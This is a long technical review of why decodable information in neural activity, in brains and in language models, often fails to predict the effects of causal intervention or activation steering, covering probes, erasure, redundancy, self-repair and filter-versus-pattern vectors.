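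Part of the gap arises because the researchers could fit their weights to a very large number of labeled trials, which a brain area may not be able to do. The weights had to account for noise that neurons share, as the probe (1, −1) did in the earlier example of two numbers with common noise. A downstream area without such weights would get a far less exact answer from the same neurons. The comparison also uses neurons from one group of mice and behavior from another, and a mouse can fail a task because it is distracted or hasn't understood the rule. These factors make the exact ratio uncertain, but they don't seem large enough to explain an 80-fold gap.

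Stringer and colleagues also warn against concluding that the fine detail is useless. Mice may need it as a first step toward a computation that a task about angles does not test.

### The part of the information that informs a choice

Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, proposed a way to combine what neurons encode with what downstream circuits read. In their example, an animal must move left when it sees green and right when it sees blue. Some features of its neural activity carry information about the color, and some carry information about the choice. They use the term "intersection" for the features whose color information informs the choice, and they argue that only these should be called the "neural code" for the task.

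A feature can carry information about both the stimulus and the animal's choice even if the stimulus information doesn't influence the choice. Imagine a neuron that fires at 0 or 10 spikes per second when the animal sees green, and at 20 or 30 when it sees blue, with both rates equally common for each color. The next circuit sends the animal left at 0 and 20, and right at 10 and 30. An observer who knows the firing rate can name both the color and the choice without error. But the animal goes left half the time whichever color it sees, so the color information has no influence on what it does.

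Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, turned the idea into a measure called intersection information. It builds on mutual information, written I(S;R), which expresses in bits how well an ideal observer could predict the stimulus S from the neural response R. With C for the choice, the intersection information II cannot exceed any of the three pairwise quantities:

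II(S;R;C) ≤ min{ I(S;R), I(R;C), I(S;C) }

In the example, the firing rate carries one bit of information about the color and one bit about the choice. The color and the choice share no information, so the intersection information is also zero.

Researchers can calculate the measure with *MINT* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2025), a software toolbox for analyzing neural recordings. It also has the usual measures of encoding and of transmission between areas, and corrections for small samples. The corrections are essential because a limited number of trials biases estimates of information, and the bias can be as large as the true value. For large populations, Lorenz and colleagues recommend first reducing the activity to a few dimensions, for example with a classifier.

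Intersection information is still a statistical quantity, so a copy of the signal that determines the choice will have high intersection information even if nothing reads the copy. Panzeri and colleagues similarly note that a brain area with no causal role can inherit information from one that has such a role. They therefore use the statistics to select candidates, then test them by manipulating the activity directly. LIP shows why the direct test matters, since its activity followed both the motion and the choice.

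### The same encoding with a different readout

Readout can change while encoding stays the same, and a study of confirmation bias gives an example. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) showed 30 volunteers a series of twelve small discs at different angles and asked them to estimate the average angle of the source that generated them. In the main condition, the volunteers also had to say after the sixth disc whether the source lay to the left or right of a line.

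The discs that came right after this judgment influenced the final estimate more if they agreed with the judgment than if they contradicted it. Park and colleagues used a model to show that three mechanisms would produce this behavior. The brain might encode contradicting discs less precisely. It might encode them well but read them out with more noise. Or the readout weights might no longer match the pattern that encodes the disc, so that the encoding and readout directions are less aligned.

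To separate encoding from readout, the researchers recorded the magnetic fields of the volunteers' brains. For each disc, they calculated how much information parietal cortex activity carried about the disc's position, and how much of that information influenced the final estimate (the intersection information). Contradicting discs remained precisely encoded, but less of the encoded information reached the estimate. The researchers conclude that the bias arises in the readout.

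Magnetic recordings from outside the head combine the activity of many neurons, so the study could have missed finer changes in the encoding. It also changed the volunteers' task but did not manipulate their neurons, so it did not test the causal step. Still, it shows why a decoder's accuracy can be a poor guide to influence within a single experiment, since the decoder would do about equally well on both kinds of disc even though they affected the estimate differently.

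### What counts as a representation

A decoder may draw on information that the brain itself does not use. For this reason, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) rejected what they called the decoder's dictum, the principle behind researchers' frequent claim that neurons "represent" whatever can be decoded from them. On their view, a pattern represents something only if a later process uses it that way. Panzeri and colleagues define a neural code in line with this view.

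Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, defend a version of the opposite view, in which recoverable information is enough for representation. They define an activation h as representing a signal s if π(h) = s for some chosen procedure π. They call π a readout, but it can be a procedure that only an outside observer runs, unlike the readout by a muscle or by V2.

They argue mainly against a third view, that a pattern represents whatever caused it. That view has trouble with mistakes and dreams. If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, the cause was a rope, but the content seems to be a snake. If a decoder trained on waking activity outputs "dog" while the person sleeps, no dog caused the activity. Defining representation by what can be recovered from the pattern handles both cases.

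To test the idea on artificial networks, Onoo and colleagues added noise to an image network's activations until the noisy activations had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the originals. From the lower and middle layers, they could still reconstruct the input image with a correlation above 0.9. They conclude that the network represents each image with a large region of possible activations rather than a single point.

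Their recovery procedure searches for an input whose activations best match the given ones, so it should find the image if the information is present in any form. A later layer instead multiplies the activation by its own fixed weights, and the noise that left the image recoverable may have changed the result a great deal. Recovering an image this way is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone changed the activation.

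The use-based view also has a problem, because use depends on the task. LIP had little effect on judgments of motion but measurably affected free choices. Fine detail in the visual cortex of mice may serve a purpose that no one has tested. On this view, a researcher would have to rule out every behavior in which a population could matter before saying that it does not represent something.

The informational definition is reasonable for studying what a system could learn to do with its activity, for instance after more training. The effect of steering, however, depends on what the existing later layers do with a changed activation. A claim of representation is therefore useful for predicting that effect only if it specifies which process reads the activity and what behavior results.

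### From brains to artificial networks

The linear algebra carries over to artificial networks because their later layers also have null spaces. As in V1, the most prominent variation in the activations need not be the variation that matters to later layers. A network's gradients also differ from one text to the next, much as readouts in the brain shift with context.

In the two-neuron example, a single muscle reads the neurons through one fixed set of weights. In a transformer, all later layers read from the same residual stream, each through several matrices of its own. A direction has no effect on the output only if no later layer responds to it or if the layers' responses cancel. Exact null spaces may therefore be rare in language models, so in practice it matters how weakly the model responds to a given direction.

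Artificial networks also remove most of the uncertainty about measurement. Semedo simulated a noise-free linear connection between two populations and found that 100 neurons sampled from 5,000 predicted only 11% of the target's variability, although the full 5,000 would have predicted all of it. In a brain, a signal that appears to have no effect may affect neurons that nobody recorded. In an artificial network whose weights are available, a researcher can record every unit and calculate the Jacobian instead of estimating it from fluctuations. Unrecorded units therefore cannot explain why the difference of means failed to make Gemma 2-2B-it refuse questions about invented things.

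Interventions in brains and language models differ just as much. The muscimol in the LIP experiment silenced a ball of tissue about 2.5 millimeters in radius, including neurons not involved in the decision, and the researchers had to compare sessions recorded at different times. A researcher with a language model can rerun the same prompt and change one direction at one token while keeping everything else the same up to that point. The researcher can also remove a signal from several places at once, which would help to settle whether a signal like LIP's is unused downstream or duplicated elsewhere.

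An intervention can be exact but unnatural. A simulation can set two neurons' firing rates to 30 and −10, and the sum of 20 would suggest that the muscle stays still, but a real neuron cannot have a negative firing rate. Similarly, adding a long vector to an activation can produce a combination of values that the network never generates on its own. The later layers' response to that combination may reveal little about how they use the activations that ordinary text produces.

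## Unused information and spare copies

If erasing a direction doesn't change the network's output, the network may not use the information at that site, or it may have another copy. Either could explain why Galeone and colleagues saw no effect when they switched off the 500 neurons, and why silencing LIP had only a small effect on monkeys' decisions.

If nothing downstream uses a variable, no vector that changes only that variable will steer the network, but if the network keeps several copies of it, changing all of them together might.

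### How unused information arises

The simplest source of unused information is the input. Because the residual stream includes the token's embedding, a probe can often recover the word itself, along with anything that depends only on the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how much a probe can learn from the word alone. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45, matching the 45 parts of speech in their dataset, so "dog" might get the label 7 wherever it occurred. They trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

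Hewitt and Liang called this a control task. ELMo's training gave it no reason to represent the random labels, yet a linear probe predicted them with 71.2% accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.8%. On real parts of speech, the two probes were almost equally accurate, at 97.2% and 97.3%. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

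The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the other probe's was 4.5. A probe with low selectivity may have reached its accuracy by memorizing words. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 compared with 31.4).

Even a probe that is highly selective on control tasks can detect a property that the network never uses. Barez and colleagues still present these tasks as a check on probes in their 2026 review.

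Information can also become decodable because it correlates with something the network uses. If a network represents how formal a text is, it is easier to decode whether a lawyer wrote it, even if no later layer uses the author's profession. Other information is a by-product of computation. If a network counts opening and closing brackets separately, a linear probe can subtract one count from the other to get the nesting depth, whether or not the network ever does the same subtraction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that this makes nesting depth easy to decode from any activation that contains both counts.

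### Erasing a property and checking the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed testing whether a network uses a property by erasing it from the network's activations. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. For each of six properties, they erased probe directions from BERT's final activations until a new linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

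Without any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of most common label | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
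| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, while erasing phrase boundaries did no damage. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure across the six properties, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

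The result for phrase boundaries depends on whether BERT can see the words it has to predict and on which layer is erased. Accuracy was so high because BERT could see those words. When the researchers hid them, BERT got 57.7% right. Erasing the ends of phrases lowered this to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Erasing phrase boundaries at middle layers also affected the output. BERT may therefore process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and have little use for them by the last one.

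A large drop in accuracy also needs checking, because erasure can remove other information that correlates with the property. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the erased labels back as extra input and retrained its last step. This fully restored its accuracy for coarse parts of speech. Accuracy for grammatical relations returned only to 73.8%, so erasing 738 of 768 directions had removed more than the intended property.

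*Amnesic Probing* treats a lack of damage as a sign that a property matters little to the model's predictions. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) casts doubt on this inference. It applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and erased the correct answer from their activations. The models' accuracy hardly changed. Disuse cannot explain this result, because a model needs information about the correct answers to keep giving them. The paper suggests that the activations are highly redundant and that the erasure removed too little. The same problem could affect the phrase-boundary result, where Elazar and colleagues removed only a few dozen directions.

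### A network that closes brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) chose a task in which they could calculate every relevant variable. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to continue strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point, so it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this string. Distance measures how far apart two brackets are in the nesting.

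The main test was whether a network chose the correct closing bracket when the opening one was at least ten positions back. The networks were at least 98% accurate, even in versions with up to 40 types of bracket and 18 levels of nesting.

Probes could decode both depth and distance. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and 0.35 with the true distance. Erasing depth did not lower accuracy. Erasing two directions for distance also had no effect, while erasing two random directions lowered accuracy by 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing eight directions for distance lowered accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random directions.

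The networks did, however, depend on attention. Where a network had to close a bracket, its second layer typically directed about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket. When the researchers blocked this one link, accuracy fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the networks close brackets by looking up the opening one, and that they don't need depth or distance to do so, even though both can be decoded.

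In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from attention's queries and keys instead of from the residual stream. Attention compares a query, computed from the activation at the current position, with a key computed from each position it could draw on. Removing 8, 16 and 32 dimensions reduced attention to the matching bracket by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89, so the seemingly inert directions may help the network find the right bracket. However, they report no random control for this experiment, and removing random directions from the residual stream had done serious damage, so the effect may not be specific to depth and distance.

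The two results could both hold because of where the probes were trained. Sharma and colleagues used activations from the last layer, after attention had found the opening bracket. If the erasure was also done there, only the output matrix came after it. The model could use depth to guide attention earlier and no longer need it by that point.

The accuracy measure was also narrow, because it tested only whether the network closed the right type of bracket. It would not detect other uses of depth. In the training strings, a bracket has to close once nesting reaches the maximum depth, and a string can end only when the depth is zero, so a network could use depth to predict both events.

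Another result in the paper suggests redundancy. A linear probe decoded the type of the bracket that had to close next with 100% accuracy, yet erasing the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking the attention link. Sharma and colleagues infer that the network uses this variable in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But attention writes its results into the residual stream, and the network's output depends only on that stream. The bracket type must therefore be there, and the erasure probably left some of it in place.

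### When one copy is not enough

Suppose a network stores a review's sentiment in five places, and later layers use the average:

output = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

If later layers average five copies, pushing one copy by 1 moves the output by 0.2, while pushing all five by 1 moves it by 1. A researcher who knows of only one copy could push it five times as far, but that might take it well outside its normal range. If later layers instead take a majority vote among five copies that agree, the result changes only when at least three are flipped, so pushing a single copy can't change the output, however strong the push.

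A probe may also find a copy of the information that later layers don't use. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation that contains the same grammatical information twice. The probe learns to read one copy, and later layers read the other. Changing the probe's copy has no effect on the output, even though the network uses that information.

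To see whether BERT contains such copies, they estimated how much information its activations carry about a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence. The first half of each activation carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the second half 2.6. The whole activation carried only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

Tucker and colleagues then trained "dropout probes", hiding a random part of each activation during training so that the probe could not depend on a single copy of the information. They used the probe to edit activations until its output changed to a different grammatical structure, then ran the rest of the model on the edited activations. One test sentence was "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall." The blank should be "was" if the man saw only the girl, and "were" if "the girl and the dog" form one phrase.

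Editing BERT's activations with ordinary probes for syntactic depth had little or no effect on its output. The same kind of edit gave only noisy results in a version of BERT trained to answer questions, which earlier work had found did not use grammatical structure. Edits with dropout probes produced much larger changes in the expected direction in both models, and edits toward the correct structure could improve the question-answering model's answers. The dropout probes gave better control even though dropout made them less accurate at decoding grammar.

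Some of the gain may come from larger edits. The compared edits satisfied the probes equally well but may have changed the activations by different amounts. But a larger edit alone would not explain why the output changed in the right direction.

The method also produced a more convincing example of decodable information going unused. In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no probe shifted the predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. Both models gave the same answer to every sentence in that test, whatever its structure, as one would expect if they ignored grammar there.

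### Echoes from earlier tokens

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, explain why transformers might produce many near-copies. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to each activation, after passing it through a matrix A:

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

If the direction v marks toxic content, a toxic word adds v to its own activation and Av to the next one. When the matrix A is far from the identity, v and Av can be nearly at right angles. Wattenberg and Viégas call duplicates like Av echo vectors.

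Suppose a researcher trains a probe for toxicity on the last token of each prompt, usually a neutral word such as "the". The probe will find Av, because any toxic word came earlier. But the toxicity of the next word may depend more on v. The best vector for reducing that toxicity would then be a mixture, c₁v + c₂Av, and the researcher would have to find the weights c₁ and c₂ by experiment.

Wattenberg and Viégas call this mismatch between the best vector for predicting behavior and the best one for steering it a "predict/control discrepancy". They cite several reports of it but describe their explanation as speculative. They also note that a probe could have found a correlation that has no effect on the output. An echo records that the previous word was toxic, and a network may use that fact differently from the toxicity of the current word, so an echo isn't quite a spare copy.

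### Later layers that make up for a loss

A network can also compensate without storing a second copy, because a later layer may change what it does when something is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They measured how much each attention layer contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

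When the researchers removed one attention layer's contribution, the score of the top answer often fell by much less than that contribution. A later attention layer increased its own contribution, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in score. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts does not explain the effect.

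In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation on ordinary text in several families of models when they replaced the output of single attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but the score falls by only 0.2 when the head's output is replaced, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the score even rose when they replaced the output of a helpful head.

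Much of this self-repair may not involve any backup. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the activation, and normalization then scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda give a rough figure of around 30% for this effect. Their paper describes the figure in some places as a share of the self-repair and in another as a share of the head's original contribution.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that counteract the output of earlier layers. If a head adds x to a word's score and later neurons subtract 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. In most cases, a few neurons did much of the repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt. In one model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens studied.

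Rushing and Nanda also consider a more general explanation, in which each layer improves on a draft of the answer. Several heads may be able to make the same improvement, and the first to make it also produces a signal that it has been made. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head makes the improvement instead. Some known backup heads behave this way, but other heads show no sign of this kind of repair.

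These experiments removed contributions rather than adding them, so they are only indirect evidence about steering. If the opposing neurons responded to a steering vector as they do to a head, they would reduce its push to 30% of its original size. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether models compensate for missing features as well as for missing contributions to the score.

### Recovering while the push continues

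McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, observed a form of recovery in the generated text. They asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward an unrelated topic. For each topic, they chose a steering strength at which the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a better answer while still being steered.

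Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 steered trials. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. The models differed in training and architecture as well as size, so the comparison does not show that size is the reason for the difference.

A model can restart its answer without any special ability to detect steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than under steering. About 95% of these restarts led to a better answer, compared with about 50% of restarts when steering continued. The question is still in the prompt, so the model can compare the answer so far with the question and return to it.

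It was harder to explain how the model then stayed on topic. The researchers compared three kinds of continuation under steering. The average relevance score was 8.7 with no text to start from, 30.4 after on-topic text that the model had written without steering, and 54.5 after a natural restart. On-topic text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from changes inside the model.

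Some internal features do contribute to self-correction. Switching off 26 features associated with it lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off comparable random features gave a rate of 4.2%. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off-topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

This kind of open recovery is too rare to explain most steering failures. Gemma 2-2B-it, which fabricated more when Galeone and colleagues steered it, made more than one attempt in only five of 4,948 trials. However, the measure misses any recovery without words such as "wait, that's not right".

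### Reaching every copy

Neuroscientists have distinguished unused signals from duplicated ones by silencing both copies. In 2016, Li and colleagues studied mice that had to plan a movement and hold the plan in memory before acting on it. The activity that encoded the plan soon recovered when they briefly silenced the premotor cortex on one side of the brain, but not when they silenced it on both sides. A researcher who had silenced only one side might have concluded that the plan did not depend on the premotor cortex.

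The other hemisphere may adapt to a loss as well as hold a duplicate. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, researchers suppressed the motor cortex on one side. The opposite hemisphere came to encode the missing direction of eye movement and helped restore the animal's performance. This resembles the later attention layers that increased their contribution after McGrath and colleagues removed an earlier one.

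Sharma and colleagues ran a small version of the two-sided test on four copies of a transformer, trained from different random starting points to make a verb agree with its subject. In three copies, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, part of the information traveled through the first layer, so blocking the second-layer link alone did not make it fail, but blocking both links did.

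Jiang ran the most systematic test of this kind, training small networks, including transformers, on tasks such as parity, in which a network reports whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. Deleting a single probe direction lowered accuracy on parity and on a second task, combining permutations, by between 0% and 4.9%. But a new probe fitted to the edited activations worked as well as the old one, scoring 0.988 in one network, compared with 0.987 before the deletion. The information could still be decoded after the deletion, so the small drops in accuracy don't show that the networks did not need it.

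Jiang then repeated the cycle of fitting and deleting until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions had been deleted. In nine of ten combinations of task and network, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. When the same number of random directions were deleted instead, they lost at most 3.9%. The networks did rely on the information, which had been present along many directions.

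In these experiments, the variable was also the answer the network had to give, and Jiang usually tested the last layer, so there was little doubt that the network used the variable. The results show that deleting one direction can fail to remove a variable the network depends on, but they don't show that networks use most of the information that probes can decode.

The one combination that lost less, 46% on average, included a network that lost nothing. Jiang deleted 23 directions from an activation in that network, which reduced a new linear probe to 51.4% accuracy (chance is 50%), yet the network still solved the task. Its output depended only on the edited activation, so the answer must have survived there in a form the probe could not read. An erasure may therefore be incomplete even when a new linear probe performs near chance.

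Complete erasure is harder in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned two language models with 130 million and 160 million parameters, whose activations have 768 numbers. Removing up to 256 directions reduced their above-chance accuracy on parity by 89% and 71%, compared with 1% and 2% for random directions. But the probe fell to chance accuracy in only 4 of the 16 runs with these models.

Jiang trained transformers to report bracket depth, and deleting 32 directions removed 83% of their accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions. Sharma and colleagues instead trained transformers to continue the bracket string, and erasing depth did not make them worse at closing the right bracket. This difference would be expected if depth is the answer in the first task and a by-product in the second. But Sharma and colleagues do not report fitting a new probe after the erasure, so some information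 about depth may have remained.

Even completely erasing a variable at one layer may not keep it out of later layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Either later layers recomputed the information, or they converted a nonlinear version into one that a linear probe could decode. To rule out every copy, a researcher would also have to erase the variable at each later layer and check with new probes.

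Researchers can run a similar test by steering more and more copies of a variable. If later layers average the copies, the effect should grow with each one steered. If they follow the majority, the effect should appear suddenly once enough copies have changed. If they don't use the variable, steering more copies should make no difference. Othello-GPT fits the first two patterns better than the third, since editing too few layers changed its predictions too little. In Liu's medical model, steering several layers at once did not help, which is evidence against spare copies being the main obstacle, although the vectors may not have reached every copy.

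## Why the best classifier can be the wrong vector to add

Steering can fail because the researcher adds the wrong vector, even if the network uses the variable at that site and has no other copy of it. Researchers often add the probe's weights, but training fits those weights to cancel noise as well as to detect the concept, and the part that cancels noise can make them a poor choice for steering.

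### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they tried to interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. One picks up the brain signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. As in the earlier example of two numbers with common noise, the best classifier has the weights (1, −1), so the second channel's weight is as large as the first's even though it contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

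Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter. Multiplying the recordings by the filter gives an estimate of the signal. They call the amount each channel changes when the signal changes a pattern. In their example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Changing an activation as if the concept had changed seems to require the pattern.

The best linear filter follows from the separation formula for a probe, w · Δμ / √(wᵀΣw), where Δμ is the difference of means μ₁ − μ₀ and Σ is the covariance within a group. Let Σ^(1/2) be the matrix whose square is Σ, and let u = Σ^(1/2)w. Then

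separation = u · (Σ^(−1/2)Δμ) / ‖u‖

The length of u cancels out, so only its direction matters, and the separation is largest when u points along Σ^(−1/2)Δμ. Converting back to w gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

If the activations in both groups follow bell curves with the same covariance, no other score separates the groups better. The inverse covariance makes w a filter by reducing the weight on directions in which activations vary widely within a group and increasing it on those in which they vary little.

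Haufe and colleagues also showed how to get from a filter back to its pattern. For a single probe, the conversion is

a = Σₕw / variance of the score w · h

where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations, with both groups together. Up to scale, each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate of the activation and the probe's score. Sadeghi and Becker apply the conversion to the optimal probe. If π is the share of examples with the concept, then Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, and setting w = Σ⁻¹Δμ gives

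Σₕw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The expression in parentheses is a single number, so the pattern of the optimal probe points along the difference of means.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose that a network's activations have two coordinates. The first averages 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and the second has nothing to do with the concept. Both contain the same shared noise, with a variance of 4, and each also has private noise with a variance of 0.1. Then

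Δμ = (2, 0)

Σ = [4.1, 4; 4, 4.1]

w ∝ (4.1, −4)

The optimal probe subtracts nearly all the shared noise and classifies about 98.8% of examples correctly. A probe along the difference of means uses only the first coordinate, including its noise, and classifies about 69% correctly. With groups of equal size, Haufe and colleagues' conversion turns the optimal probe's weights, (4.1, −4), into about (0.24, 0), which points along the difference of means.

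Suppose the later layers compute an output y = g · h. The table gives the change in y from adding a vector of length 1 to h.

| What later layers read (g) | Push along the difference of means | Push along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the coordinates, (1, 1) | 1.000 | 0.017 |
| Same combination as the probe, (0.716, −0.698) | 0.716 | 1.000 |
| Second coordinate only, (0, 1) | 0 | −0.698 |

If later layers read the sum, pushing along the difference of means changes their output about 57 times as much as pushing along the probe. If they read the activation as the probe does, pushing along the probe has about 1.4 times the effect of pushing along the difference of means. If they read only the second coordinate, their output is unrelated to the concept, but pushing along the probe still changes it.

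Adding the probe direction to an activation barely changes the sum. The average activation without the concept is (−1, 0). Adding about (1.02, −1.00) to it, which lies along the probe, raises the probe's score to that of an average activation with the concept. Raising the concept from −1 to 1 while lowering the shared noise by about 1 in both coordinates would produce the same change. The drop in noise doesn't affect the probe's score, but it cancels almost all of the concept's effect on the sum.

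The activations are the same in every row of the table, so they can't determine on their own which vector to add. For a small push of fixed length, the best direction is the gradient g, which depends on the later layers. For any set of stored activations, you could choose later layers that make any given vector the best push. Requiring the vector to detect the concept well doesn't narrow the choice much either, because several nearly perpendicular vectors can detect the same concept, as Galeone and colleagues found with invented entities.

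The difference of means is still worth trying first. If the readout is linear, the average output with the concept minus the average output without it is exactly g · Δμ. Adding Δμ to an activation changes the output by that same amount, whatever g is, while adding the probe's weights may not. In a transformer, the match for Δμ is only approximate, because the response is nonlinear and other token positions also contribute to the output.

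The argument for the probe is that a network that needs the concept would also benefit from filtering out noise, since reading the sum in this example would identify the concept only about 60% of the time. But the "noise" may be useful to the network for another purpose. Haufe and colleagues point out that in brain recordings it includes the activity of every process the researcher isn't studying. In a model's activations, the shared variation might reflect a review's length or formality, which later layers may need.

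### Weights that the data barely constrain

The probe in the example has the right weights for its task, but in practice researchers estimate weights from limited data. The errors in those estimates can harm control even more than prediction. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) proposes this explanation for a puzzle in vision science.

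Researchers can use artificial neural networks to predict how neurons in the visual system respond to natural images, and then to design images that should drive those neurons. Models that predict well do not always design images that work. The ones that fail tend to add high-frequency detail that has little effect on real neurons. Some of these models can still predict which images designed with other models will work.

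Wang and colleagues explain this with linear regression. A model predicts a neuron's response to an image by multiplying the image's features x by weights w, and only the product w · x has to be accurate. Fine detail varies little among natural images, so errors in its weights hardly affect the predictions, and fitting the model to those images does little to correct them. But to control the neuron, a researcher changes the image along w itself, which adds those errors to the image.

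Suppose a neuron's true weights on two image features are (1, 0), and a regression estimates them as (1, 3). If the features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the predicted and actual responses still have a correlation above 0.999. But for a change of length 1 along the estimated weights, the predicted response rises by 3.16 and the actual response by only 0.32. The regression model can still predict the neuron's responses to images made with a better model, because those images change the second feature very little.

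A probe has the same weakness because its formula contains Σ⁻¹. In the two-coordinate example, the noise has a variance of 0.1 along (1, −1) and 8.1 along (1, 1), so the probe gives a difference between the groups 81 times as much weight in the first direction as in the second. It would magnify a sampling error in the first direction just as much. Language-model activations have thousands of coordinates, and researchers often have fewer examples than coordinates. The estimated Σ then has no inverse, and the probe's direction depends partly on how strongly the researcher penalizes large weights when fitting it (regularization).

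The regression theory is a simplified linear account of a model's predictions about a separate system. In a language model, a researcher can calculate the gradient of the later layers directly and check whether the probe's weights align with it.

### Input-side and output-side directions

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, make a more general objection to adding a probe's weights to an activation. They call it a type mismatch, because the weights are a rule for measuring activations, not a change in an activation.

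The difference is visible in the last step of a language model, which computes each token's score as λ · γ, where λ is the final activation and γ is the token's row in the output matrix. The row for "queen" minus the row for "king" is an output-side direction, and its dot product with λ is how much higher "queen" scores than "king". An input-side direction is a difference between activations, such as the activation after "she is the" minus the activation after "he is the".

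Rescaling the activations affects the difference of means and the optimal probe's weights in opposite ways. Suppose we double the first number in each activation and halve the weights that read it, so the network's predictions stay the same. The first coordinate of the difference of means doubles along with the activations, while the probe's weight on that coordinate is halved. Adding the difference of means therefore has the same effect in both versions of the network, but adding α times the probe's weights does not.

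More generally, an invertible matrix A can transform both sides while leaving every token score unchanged:

(A⁻ᵀλ) · (Aγ) = λ · γ

In earlier work, Park and colleagues introduced the causal inner product, which corresponds to a particular choice of A. It places activations and token vectors in one shared space, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Without such a choice, the ordinary angle between an input-side and an output-side direction has no fixed meaning, which is another reason not to judge a steering vector by its cosine with a probe.

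In the 2026 paper, Park and colleagues propose a repair called dual steering. It represents an activation by the average of all the token rows, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives the tokens. The researcher adds the probe's weights to this average, then finds the activation that would produce the new average. For a small push, this amounts to adding

tC⁻¹w

to the activation, where t sets the strength and C is the covariance of the token rows under the model's current predictions. Haufe and colleagues' conversion uses the covariance of the activations, which is a property of the data. Dual steering uses C, which depends on how the output responds.

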